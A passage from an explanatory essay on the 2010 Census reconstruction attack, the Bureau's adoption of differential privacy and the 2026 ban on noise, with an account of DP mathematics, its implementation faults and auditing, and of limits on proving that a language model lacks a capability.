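Someone on the block must be 36, the median age, because the median of five ages is always one of them. None of the female residents is 36, so one man is 36 and the other is 66. Only one set of people fits the table, and the attacker now has their complete records: a girl of 9, a married woman of 34, a married man of 36, a married woman of 65 and a married man of 66.

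Rounding would help only a little. If the agency gave the mean age of the married people as 50, the attacker would still know that the child was a girl between 9 and 12.

### The attack on the 2010 tables

On a larger scale, an attacker can turn every published total into an equation and have a computer look for records that satisfy all of them. Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bureau, did this for the whole country. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from 2010 to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in the census, whether the person is Hispanic). For inhabited areas, these tables contained about 5 billion figures that could not be derived from one another, or 16 per person.

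The records for some blocks could be reconstructed without a computer. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gives the resident's race as White, a second shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. No table contains the whole record, but anyone can assemble it from the three in a minute.

On larger blocks, more than one set of records may fit. Two of the tables give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, so only race, ethnicity and exact age within a group are uncertain. The team calculated how much any two fitting sets could differ, with ages grouped in this way. On 70% of occupied blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set fits, so the reconstruction must be perfect. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records in any fitting set can contain any error. The calculation uses only published data,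 so an attacker can tell which blocks have a certain reconstruction.

"Perfect" means identical to the swapped file, which differs slightly from what people answered. When the team compared its reconstruction with the original answers, 91.9% of records agreed with ages grouped, but only 46.6% agreed with exact ages. The blocks whose reconstruction is certain are small, averaging 22 residents compared with 50 for all occupied blocks, so they make up 70% of the blocks but contain only 31% of the population.

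Even with those limits, the result refutes the assumption behind the 2010 rules. For tens of millions of people, the Bureau had published the equivalent of records that its own rules prohibited it from releasing.

### Adding names

The reconstructed records have no names, so the team then ran a linkage attack. They matched the records to a file of named people by block, sex and age, added the reconstructed race and ethnicity to each name, and checked the result against the person's census answers.

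The team tried two such files. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37% of its usable entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. With this file, the attack produced 166 million matches, of which 68 million (41%) were correct. The other file contained names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. With it, 209 million of 268 million matches (78%) were correct.

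The Bureau had announced different figures before the final paper appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2025. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, gave the first in 2019, and the Bureau submitted new ones to a court in 2021.

| Announced | Attacker's file | Matches | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Commercial | 138 million | 52 million |
| 2021 | Census | about 237 million | about 178 million |
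| Final paper | Commercial | 166 million | 68 million |
| Final paper | Census | 268 million | 209 million |

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, note that the Bureau had called the risk very small in 2018, and they attribute the whole increase to a change in how it counted matches. The Bureau did change its counting, notably its treatment of ages. But the two results in the final paper use the same reconstruction and the same way of counting, and the second, which assumes a better-informed attacker, is three times as high. Most of the increase since 2019 therefore seems to come from that assumption.

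The reconstruction results also changed, because a later version used more tables. The earlier version used 32 and found that reconstruction was certain for 65% of blocks, which held 82.9 million people. Two more tables, on race, made it certain for another 14.3 million people. Those people's records had not changed, and both tables had been public since the original release.

### The case against the Bureau's conclusions

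Critics argue that none of this shows that the 2010 Census put anyone's privacy at risk. Muralidhar and Ruggles note that there is no documented case of an outsider identifying a real person from the published census tables. An attacker can recover only the swapped file, in which the Bureau had already moved some of the people most at risk. Reconstruction alone may also be harmless. If a table contains only the sex of several thousand people, anyone can rebuild it from the two totals without learning anything about a particular person.

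Muralidhar and Ruggles also consider the reconstruction trivial. On one Manhattan block, the tables show 44 White women aged 22 to 24, 43 of them not Hispanic, so one is Hispanic. Another table shows two Hispanic women of that age, so the second is not White. The block has no Hispanic Asian residents, and the other tables rule out every remaining category for her except "other race". Muralidhar and Ruggles find that with slightly broader categories, this kind of subtraction recovers the records of everyone on 88% of occupied blocks.

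Muralidhar and Ruggles's strongest objection to the matching concerns people whose records are identical. Suppose ten non-Hispanic White women aged 22 to 24 live on a block. The attack assigns their ten names to the ten records at random. Since the records are identical, every assignment passes the check, and the Bureau counts all ten women as correctly identified. But the check confirms only that ten named women live there, which the attacker already knew. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique on their block by sex and age group, and argue that nobody else can be identified this way.

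Even when the attack identified race correctly, it may have contributed little. Ruggles and Van Riper found it roughly as accurate as a simulation that assigned characteristics at random from national statistics. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used an even simpler method, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on a person's block. This guess requires only an address and was right 75% of the time for 98% of people. For 11% of people it was virtually always right, because everyone on their block gave the same answer.

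Francis made these guesses from 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new 2020 method. Either that method fails to protect people, or inferring someone's race from census tables is not a breach of privacy. Francis thinks it is not a breach, because the Bureau says it wants people to be able to draw such conclusions. If so, the attack's success rate is the wrong measure, and the Bureau had not made the case for its new method.

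### The Bureau's reply

Abowd and colleagues reject the comparison by Ruggles and Van Riper because it let one real person count as a match for several simulated ones, which inflated its success. They accept the broader point about guessing. The final paper includes two guessing methods, and picking a block's most common answer does about as well as the attack for the population as a whole.

They argue that the right comparison is with what an attacker could infer if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people were recorded as White in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if she had not answered. But suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's record, an attacker would guess that this person was White too. If the tables let the attacker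 get the person's race right, they must have revealed the person's own answer.

The team therefore looked at people who were alone in their sex and age group on their block, whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common on the block, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The table compares success rates for an attacker who has the census-quality file.

| Method | Correct for everyone matched | Correct for these unusual people |
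|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

With the commercial file, the attack was right about 95.4% of them.

These figures rebut the most serious objections. Someone who is unique by sex and age group cannot be mixed up with a neighbour, so the problem of the ten identical women does not arise. The guessers fail because these people are unlike those around them. Swapping was meant to protect people like this, but it had not protected most of them.

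The result covers fewer people than the early headlines suggested. The 3.4 million in the paper's summary is the size of the group, of whom the attack matched 2.4 million and was right about 2.3 million. The team used the confidential answers to decide who belonged in the group. An attacker without those answers would have to pick out reconstructed records that looked unusual. Some of these would be wrong because of swapping, and the 95% figure does not measure how often that happens. The result for the commercial file counts only people whose address in that file was correct.

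Race and ethnicity are also rarely secret. Abowd and colleagues suggest that people would care more about tables that reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more residents than a lease allows, but they did not reconstruct any of these. Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that reconstruction would work as well for them, because the Bureau did not publish family relationships in the same detailed combinations, but no test has settled the question.

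The critics were right that the national figures of 52 million or 209 million people are a poor measure of lost privacy, but the tables did reveal the answers of a smaller group, probably a few million people, who stood out on their blocks. Whether that justified a new method depends on how much harm the disclosure could do and how much accuracy the country should give up to prevent it, and the attack could not measure either.

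The two sides also disagree about how the claim about the 2010 tables failed. The Bureau said that swapping had been good enough at the time and that advances in technology had since weakened it. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that anyone could have done the subtraction in 2010, and they suspect that the Bureau knew this and judged the risk of identification to be small. They are largely right on this point, because the assumption that tables were safer than records was already wrong when the Bureau relied on it. Technology did make some difference, since better software helped to prove which reconstructions were certain and the commercial data available to attackers had improved by 2020.

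### Attacking its own release

Abowd and colleagues compare their work to tests in which a company hires people to break into its computer systems. The Bureau had particular reason to run the test itself because, although any outsider could reconstruct the records, only the Bureau had the confidential answers needed to find out how often an attacker would be right about a named person. It published the result, a sample of the reconstructed records from 29 census tracts, and programs and data that let others repeat the reconstruction.

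Publication improved the work because critics found that the first figures were not compared with guessing, and the final paper added that comparison, which changed what the national totals meant. But according to Muralidhar and Ruggles, the Bureau announced its new method in September 2017 and released no details of the attack until 2021, after it had collected the 2020 census answers. By then, outside criticism could hardly affect the decision.

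AI developers could test their old claims in the same way. A developer usually still has the models it released two or three years ago, including versions without safeguards, which outsiders cannot get. It could attack one of these models with current methods, compare the result with what it claimed at release, and publish both. The Bureau's experience suggests publishing the method with the first result and including a baseline. For a dangerous capability, the baseline would be what the same people could do without the model.

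### The new method and its costs

In 2017 Abowd called the mathematics of reconstruction the "death knell" for detailed public tables as agencies had traditionally prepared them. The Bureau decided to protect the 2020 Census with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what is published. It did this by adding random amounts, or *noise*, to the counts. The Bureau's data protection committee judged the simulated attack's success rates unacceptable and ruled out another release under the 2010 method.

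The Bureau applied the new method to the 2010 answers and published the results, starting in October 2019, so that users could see the effect. Users complained that the figures were too inaccurate, and the Bureau reduced the noise several times. It approved the final settings for the main detailed tables in October 2022.

Abowd and colleagues compared the 2020 method with two versions of swapping. When they swapped 5% of households, the attack was correct for 97% of the unusual people it matched. Even when they swapped half of all households, it was correct for 78%. With the 2020 method, it was correct for 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's answers. They conclude that withholding more figures could also have stopped the attack, but would have made the data too poor for drawing voting districts.

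The protection made the data much less accurate in small places. When the team applied the 2020 method to the 2010 answers, only 8% of records on blocks with fewer than ten people matched the originals on sex, age group, race and ethnicity. On blocks with 1,000 or more people, 77% did. For the swapped file that the Bureau used in 2010, the figures were 74% and 99%. This is a harsh test, because few people use single records and much of the noise cancels out when users add blocks together. Other Bureau researchers found the 2020 data accurate enough for redistricting.

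Muralidhar and Ruggles list impossible results, including blocks that are entirely under water but have residents, and blocks where children live without any adults. In 2010 the Bureau had kept the population of every block unchanged from the confidential data. In 2020 it did so only for whole states, and it advised users not to rely on figures for single blocks. Its population and housing tables were also no longer consistent with each other. Swapping had introduced errors too, but the Bureau kept the details secret, so users had less reason to notice them.

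The National Academies' 2023 assessment of the 2020 Census listed late publication, fewer detailed tables and less accurate figures for small areas among the drawbacks of the change. The main detailed tables came out in May 2023, three years after the census, while their 2010 equivalent took less than a year and a half. The pandemic caused part of the delay, but much of it came from the Bureau designing and adjusting a new system while the census was under way.

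### The ban on noise and the 2030 Census

The Bureau had expected to refine the new method for 2030. On June 4, 2026, its parent department, the Department of Commerce, ended that plan with an order titled *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). North Carolina's state budget office quotes the order's central rule that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies" (NC OSBM, 2026).

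According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau may still *coarsen* data, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages into wider ranges, and may withhold figures as a last resort. It may not add noise, swap records or publish synthetic data, so the order forbids the main methods of both the 2010 and the 2020 Census. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 Census. The order does not affect tables already published.

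The Bureau describes the order as a positive shift that puts accuracy first, and the complaints about the 2020 data show why that appeals to many users. But the order leaves Title 13 in force and does not weaken reconstruction attacks. Under the Dinur–Nissim theorem, the Bureau can defend against these attacks with larger errors or fewer answers, and the order largely rules out larger errors, apart from rounding. Totals for wider groups are still exact, so the Bureau will have to publish many fewer of them if it wants comparable protection.

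Bureau officials conceded in August that they would no longer be able to publish some data they had released in the past, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that key statistics for redistricting are among those at risk.

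Small communities stand to lose the most, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) by APDU, an association of people who use public data. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish. It also reports an indefinite delay to the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's largest annual household survey. Rounding and grouping do not guarantee accuracy, and a table with noise is often closer to the truth than a rounded one. APDU says that even some critics of the 2020 method oppose the ban.

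Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the department issued the order with immediate effect and no public comment. Dwork (2026), a co-inventor of differential privacy, objected in a guest post on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, and other leading researchers in the field cosigned the post.

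Opponents had already challenged the 2020 method in court. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that Alabama sued over differential privacy in 2021 and that a federal court dismissed the case. In September 2025 America First Legal, a group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, joined a lawsuit seeking to ban the method from the 2030 Census.

The COUNT Act, a House bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would end the Bureau's use of differential privacy six months after becoming law. The law would matter even with the order in place, because a later administration can withdraw an order on its own but needs Congress to change a law.

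The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) discusses a proposal to republish the 2020 results without differential privacy. If the new tables were exact and as detailed as those for 2010, they would expose the 2020 answers to the attack the Bureau changed its method to prevent.

The Bureau has not decided how it will protect the 2030 Census. It has changed its research plans to comply with the order and intends to publish trial tables for comment in mid-2027. Users will be able to see from these how much detail they would lose. They will also need to know how well the tables withstand reconstruction, which the Bureau can test with programs it has already written.

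## Differential privacy, a guarantee that does not depend on known attacks

The Census Bureau can run its existing attack programs on the trial tables for 2030, but this will show only whether the tables withstand those programs. For the 2020 tables, it had a mathematical proof based on differential privacy, which limits how much more anyone can learn about a person if that person's data is included in a release. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The publisher sets how strict the limit is by choosing a number, epsilon (ε). The proof assumes that the publisher's software implements the mathematics correctly.

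Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition of differential privacy in 2006. Building on the Dinur–Nissim theorem, they looked for a condition on the publishing procedure that would protect people whatever an attacker did with the results.

### The definition

Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces something to publish, with an element of chance. Let *x* and *x*′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the original paper, call *M* ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

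Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*].

One person's data can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. Since *x* and *x*′ are interchangeable, the result must also be at least 1/e^ε times as likely. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a table has a 20% chance of leading an insurer to raise a woman's premium. If the agency had left her out of the data, the chance would have been between 18.1% and 22.1%.

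The definition limits the ratio of the two probabilities because a limit on their difference would allow serious breaches. If an agency published each person's complete record with a probability of one in a thousand, adding one person to the data would change the probability of any result by at most 0.001. But with a million people in the data, the agency would publish about a thousand complete records. No finite ε allows this, because a person's record can appear in the output only if that person is in the data, which makes the ratio infinite.

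For the same reason, a procedure that doesn't use randomness cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores the data and always publishes the same thing. If adding one person changes an exact total from 12 to 13, the output "13" goes from impossible to certain. Rounding leaves the same problem for anyone whose presence moves a figure across a rounding boundary. Rounding, grouping and withholding figures, the methods that the Department of Commerce still allows the Bureau to use, therefore cannot provide this guarantee at any value of ε.

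### A survey with coin flips

Social scientists used a method that satisfies the definition decades before the definition existed. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

A person who has cheated answers yes with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and a person who has not cheated answers yes with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer no, in the other direction. This *randomised response* therefore satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

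Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain man has cheated, which makes the odds 1 to 9. The attacker sees that the man answered yes. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should multiply the odds by 3, because a cheat is three times as likely as a non-cheat to answer yes. The new odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the man had answered no, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 27, a probability of 3.6%.

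The 10% already takes into account what else the attacker knows. An attacker who has heard gossip about the man might start at 50% and end at 75%, but the survey still multiplies the odds by no more than 3. That limit also holds whatever the attacker learns later. If a former business partner talks to the press in ten years, the attacker may become nearly certain, but would have become nearly as certain without the survey.

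The researcher can still estimate how common cheating is. If 300 of 1,000 people have cheated, about 225 of them will answer yes, and so will about 175 of the other 700, for a total of 400. Subtracting the 250 yes answers expected from the coins alone and doubling the remainder gives 300. The estimate is typically off by about 27 people, because the coin flips rarely balance exactly.

### Adding noise to a count

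The error can be much smaller if people trust someone to hold their true answers. That person, the *curator*, counts the true answers and adds noise once, to the total. The usual choice is noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

*h*(*y*) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|*y*|).

One person can change a count by at most 1. If *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) are the true counts in the two datasets, then for any published value *t* the ratio of the densities is

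e^(−ε|*t* − *f*(*x*)|) / e^(−ε|*t* − *f*(*x*′)|) ≤ e^(ε|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|) ≤ e^ε,

which is the limit that the definition requires.

Suppose an attacker knows everything about a clinic's patients except whether one woman has diabetes, so the true number of diabetics is either 12 or 13. With ε = ln 3, the clinic publishes a noisy count of 14.2. This is 2.2 away from 12 and 1.2 away from 13, so it is exactly three times as likely if she has diabetes as if she doesn't. A published count of 12.4 would be about 1.25 times as likely if she doesn't have diabetes as if she does.

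The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.3 here, and exceeds 3 in either direction one time in 27. For the survey of 1,000 people, this noise is about a twentieth of the error from coin flips. Its size does not depend on how many people are in the data, so it hardly matters in the total for a city but can overwhelm the total for a small census block.

For other statistics, the curator has to work out the *sensitivity*, the most that one person's data could change the result, and scale the noise in proportion. A total of incomes, each capped at $100,000, needs noise 100,000 times as large as a count does. Some detailed tables need less noise than their size suggests. If a table divides a town's residents into 50 age groups, adding or removing one person changes only one of the 50 figures, so each figure needs no more noise than a single count would.

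### Why the guarantee does not expire

The definition does not depend on an attacker's methods, knowledge or computing power. The limit applies to every possible output, and it still applies however someone processes the output afterwards, a property called *post-processing* that has a short proof.

Let *g* be any procedure that someone applies to the published result, and let *r* stand for whatever random choices *g* makes. For a set *S* of final conclusions, let *S*ᵣ be the set of published results that *g* turns into a conclusion in *S* when its random choices are *r*. Then

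Pr[*g*(*M*(*x*), *r*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*ᵣ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*ᵣ] = e^ε · Pr[*g*(*M*(*x*′), *r*) ∈ *S*].

Since this holds for every *r*, it also holds on average over *r*, so the output of *g* satisfies the same limit as the published result.

The proof does not require *g* to exist yet or to run in a reasonable time. For example, *g* could match the release with a voter list, solve five billion equations at once, or set a language model to search the internet for each person in turn. Most encryption lacks comparable protection because it relies on certain calculations being too slow for an attacker, and a better algorithm can make them fast enough.

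The only condition is that *g* does not use the confidential data again. Under that condition, the publisher can use post-processing too. An agency can change negative counts to zero or adjust its tables so that they add up, without weakening the protection.

k-anonymity and its successors are conditions on the published table, and the publisher has to guess what an attacker might match it with. Differential privacy is a condition on the procedure that produces the table and requires no such guess.

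### Inferences from a population

Differential privacy does not prevent people from using facts about a group to draw conclusions about one of its members. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A differentially private study finds that smokers often get lung disease, and the attacker concludes that she is at high risk. The conclusion may harm her, for instance if the attacker sells insurance. But the study would have found almost the same link without her data, so leaving the study would not have helped her.

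The dispute over guessing a person's race from their neighbours' race was partly about the same point. Under differential privacy, such a guess is a breach only to the extent that the person's own answer made it more accurate.

Agencies could measure risk in other ways, such as how sure an attacker ends up, or how much surer than before. A U.S. Census Bureau working paper by Jarmin and colleagues (2023), *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, compares these measures against a list of desirable properties and finds that none has them all. Comparing what an attacker can infer with and without the person's data satisfies the most, and measuring how sure the attacker ends up satisfies the fewest. Several of the paper's authors had helped develop or defend the 2020 method, and the result depends on which properties they listed. Even so, the alternatives have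 an awkward consequence. If any confident conclusion about a person counts as a breach, then a study showing that smoking is dangerous breaches the privacy of every smoker, including those who never took part.

### How losses add up

Each release from the same data reveals a little more. If two procedures use independent noise and satisfy the definition with ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of any pair of results can change by a factor of at most e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the epsilons add up. This rule is called *composition*, and it holds even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

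Suppose the researcher repeats the tax survey ten times and everyone flips new coins each time. The man's answers can now multiply an attacker's odds by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, instead of 3. If he answers yes all ten times, an attacker who started at 10% reaches 99.98%. A man who has cheated would more typically answer yes eight times and no twice, which multiplies the odds by 3⁶ and takes the attacker to 98.8%, even though each survey on its own protected him reasonably well.

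To keep the total at ln 3, the researcher would have to make each survey much noisier, or ask once and reuse the answers. Reusing them adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing. For counts with Laplace noise, giving ten answers under the same total limit requires ten times as much noise in each as giving one. A publisher who wants to answer more questions about the same people therefore has to make each answer less accurate, which is how differential privacy stays consistent with the Dinur–Nissim theorem.

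Composition also applies when publishers don't know about each other. If two hospitals have some of the same patients and each publishes data with ε, the combined releases satisfy differential privacy with 2ε. k-anonymity and its successors failed in this situation.

The total privacy loss that a publisher is willing to allow is its *privacy budget*. Once the budget runs out, the publisher has to stop answering questions about those data or raise the budget, which the mathematics does not prevent. Raising it doesn't change the limit on what the old releases reveal, but the earlier promise about the total no longer holds. Anyone who wants to know how much all the releases together might reveal therefore needs an up-to-date account of them.

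### How large epsilon should be

Dwork and colleagues treat ε as a matter of policy. This table gives the most that an attacker could learn at several values.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Attacker who starts at 10% | Attacker who starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10.9% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% | 0.015% |
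| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 17.14 | 28 million times | almost 100% | 96.5% |

The current official advice in the United States is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais (2023) wrote that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations had used values between 1 and 20, but experiments had shown that values near the top of that range do not always protect people. When NIST released the final version in March 2025, it quoted co-author Gary Howarth as saying that there was no simple answer to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations had to decide each time.

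In practice, engineers often choose ε by looking at what others have chosen. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, observe that a few informal lists, including one on a personal blog, are becoming the standard for designing new systems. They propose that NIST host a public registry, building on an existing one with just over 30 entries. This would make careless choices easier to spot. However, a list of common values shows only what is customary. If most organisations have chosen a high ε, a newcomer who copies them will not protect anyone very well.

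### The epsilon of the 2020 Census

In June 2021 the Census Bureau set ε at 19.61 for the redistricting data, the first detailed tables from the 2020 Census. Tables about people accounted for 17.14 of this and tables about housing for 2.47. On its own, the limit for the tables about people guarantees very little, because it would allow an attacker who began with odds of a million to one against a fact about someone to become almost certain of it (last row of the table above).

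There are reasons to think the real protection is better than that. The Bureau used a variant of the definition suited to normally distributed noise, which measures the loss with a different number, ρ (rho). To convert ρ into ε, someone has to choose a small probability δ (delta) that the loss will exceed e^ε. The choice makes a large difference. Near and Darais show that ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1.45 when δ is 0.01 and to ε = 4.39 when δ is 10⁻²⁰. The Bureau's ε of 17.14 comes from a ρ of 2.56 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, so it describes an extremely unlikely outcome.

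When the noise is normally distributed, the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change is too, with a mean of at most ρ and a standard deviation of at most √(2ρ). Here those limits are 2.56 and 2.26. An attacker who started at 10% would typically multiply the odds by about 13 and reach 59%. About one time in six, the attacker would get past 93%. A factor of 13 is far less than the 28 million in the table, but it is still a lot to learn about someone. These figures assume the best-informed attacker possible, who knows every other person's answers and needs to work out only one.

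Real attackers know much less. In the Bureau's experiment, the reconstruction attack did about as well as guessing against the 2020 method. This result is the best reason to believe that the method protects people in practice, but the experiment tested only one known attack. A better attack could do much better than guessing without violating the guarantee. Because ε is so large, much of the practical case for the method can go out of date even though the proof will not.

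After the redistricting data, the Bureau released further tables from the same answers in May and September 2023 and planned more for 2024, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). Each release adds to the total privacy loss. Even so, the method has a clear advantage over the swapping it replaced, because the Bureau can publish exactly how it adds noise without helping an attacker. Outsiders can therefore calculate the limit and decide whether it is good enough.

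### Conditions outside the proof

A value of ε means little unless the publisher states what counts as one person's data. Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose the stand publishes its sales figures with ε = 0.1, which is very strong, but protects single purchases instead of customers. An attacker wants to know whether that customer bought fewer than 30 drinks or more than 200. These possibilities differ by at least 172 purchases, and the privacy losses add up over purchases, so the figures could change the attacker's odds by a factor of up to e^17.2. That limit is about as loose as the one for the redistricting data.

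Taxi data in which each trip is protected separately has the same weakness, since it can still reveal where a regular passenger lives. The usual remedy is to keep only a fixed number of trips or purchases per person and increase the noise to match. A related problem arises when relatives share a trait, because an attacker can learn about it from all their records. For four relatives, the limit for the group is e^(4ε). With emails, photographs or video, it may be impossible to decide whose data a file contains, because one person's email can describe another.

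Even for simple records, some publishers compare datasets with and without a person, while others compare datasets in which the person's answers differ. Changing someone's answers amounts to removing one record and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the first convention may be only 2ε under the second. *We Need a Standard* (2025) found that existing registries do not always make clear what unit a deployment protects, even though epsilons cannot be compared without that information.

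The guarantee also covers only what the publisher releases through the protected procedure. Suppose a village clinic adds noise to its annual tables, but the local council publishes the exact number of residents with tuberculosis every month. If that number rises from 2 to 3 in the month that one family moves in, the clinic's noise does not protect anyone in the family. The Bureau published exact state populations from the 2020 Census. One person is not noticeable in a total that large, but the Bureau had to judge this for itself because the proof does not cover exact figures.

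If noise is added only at the end, someone has to hold the true answers, and anyone who steals them bypasses the protection completely. Google and Apple have avoided this risk in some products by adding noise on each user's device before collecting anything, as in the coin-flip survey, but this makes the results much less accurate. Near and Darais note that Apple's system for estimating how often people use each emoji gives useful results only for the most popular ones.

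### Faults in the software

The proofs use real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that this difference left all four publicly available general-purpose systems for differential privacy open to the same attack.

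A typical program makes Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random number. It can draw only a limited set of random numbers, so there are gaps between the noise values it can produce. The gaps fall in different places when the true count is 12 than when it is 13, so some published values are possible with only one of the two counts. An attacker who sees such a value knows for certain which count is true. Mironov needed only a few queries to breach the guarantee.

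This discovery disproved the claim that these four programs did what the theorem about Laplace noise describes, but the theorem itself still holds. The claim about the programs had rested on nobody having found a fault, so it could go out of date like any other absence claim. A developer can correct the program for later releases, but any figures the faulty version produced are already public.

Mironov proposed a repair that rounds the noisy result coarsely, which makes ε slightly larger. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) describes a method that avoids floating-point arithmetic by using only whole-number noise. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) reported new floating-point attacks on existing libraries ten years after Mironov's and proposed another repair.

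Programs can also get the sensitivity wrong. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) describes Mironov's example in which one person's data should change a total by 1. Because the program rounds after each addition, the computed total changes by 129. If the program adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1, the true limit is e^(129ε). Even when the arithmetic is correct, timing can reveal whether someone is in the data. An outsider who can write queries can write one that runs slowly only when Joe is in the data, and measure how long the answer takes.

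Near and Darais advise organisations to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own code. This is sensible, although the 2022 attacks were on libraries that people already used. A stronger check is to prove that the program itself, including its rounding, satisfies the definition. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* applied this check in November 2026 to a small version of the Laplace method that uses 16-bit numbers and starts from one of only 2,048 random values. It formally proved that the program is not differentially private at the ε it should satisfy. This is apparently the first such proof for floating-point Laplace noise, although researchers had known about the fault for 14 years.

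### Auditing a guarantee by attack

Someone who cannot inspect a program can still test it by attack. The tester picks two datasets that differ in one person's data, runs the program many times on each, and tries to tell from the outputs which dataset it used. Let *S* be the set of outputs that lead the tester to answer that the person is in the data. By the definition, the tester's rate of correct detections can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. Turning this around,

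ε ≥ ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Suppose a company claims ε = ln 3 for its software, which means the detection rate can be at most 3 times the false alarm rate. The tester runs the software 10,000 times on each dataset, detects the person in 4,000 of the runs that include her data, and raises a false alarm in 1,000 of the runs that don't. The ratio is 4, or at least about 3.7 after allowing for chance, so the claim is false. Either the software has a bug or the proof has a mistake.

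If the ratio had been 2, the tester would have learned only that ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.7. The true value could be 1.1, as the company claims, or much higher, because another attack or another pair of datasets might give a higher ratio. The test gives a lower bound, as a capability evaluation does, but here a proof also gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the tester knows roughly how much the software reveals. If the lower bound is above the upper one, there is an error in the proof, the software or the test.

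Audits work best for small values of ε. Suppose the tester detects the person every time and never raises a false alarm in *n* runs. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so the highest lower bound the test can establish for ε is ln(*n*/3), which is 8.1 for 10,000 runs. Catching a program that exceeded a stated ε of 17.14 would take at least 83 million runs on each dataset. A publisher that chooses a very large ε therefore makes a weak promise that outsiders can hardly test by attack, so they have to check the proof and the code instead.

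## Whether the absence of a capability can be guaranteed in the same way

Differential privacy puts a proven upper limit on what a release can reveal, but no comparable proof exists that a general-purpose language model lacks a dangerous capability. Researchers have proved narrower guarantees about models and several limits on what testers and filters can do.

### What the privacy guarantee relies on

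A statistical agency knows what it has to protect, because each person's data sit in their own record. A model builds up a skill such as finding software flaws from many documents, most of them harmless, so no single record contains it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that models also pick up latent patterns in their training data and combine them into new outputs. A developer could train a model with differential privacy, which would limit the influence of any one document, but privacy losses add up across documents. If a skill depends on 10,000 documents and ε is 0.1 for each, the limit for all of them together is e^1000, which is too large to constrain the model in practice.

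The agency also controls the procedure through which outsiders learn about the confidential answers. The proof about post-processing limits what anyone can later learn about the data from an output, but not what they can do with the output. With a model, the user's additions may make it dangerous. A better scaffold, a set of research papers or a short training run can turn a model that fails a task into one that succeeds.

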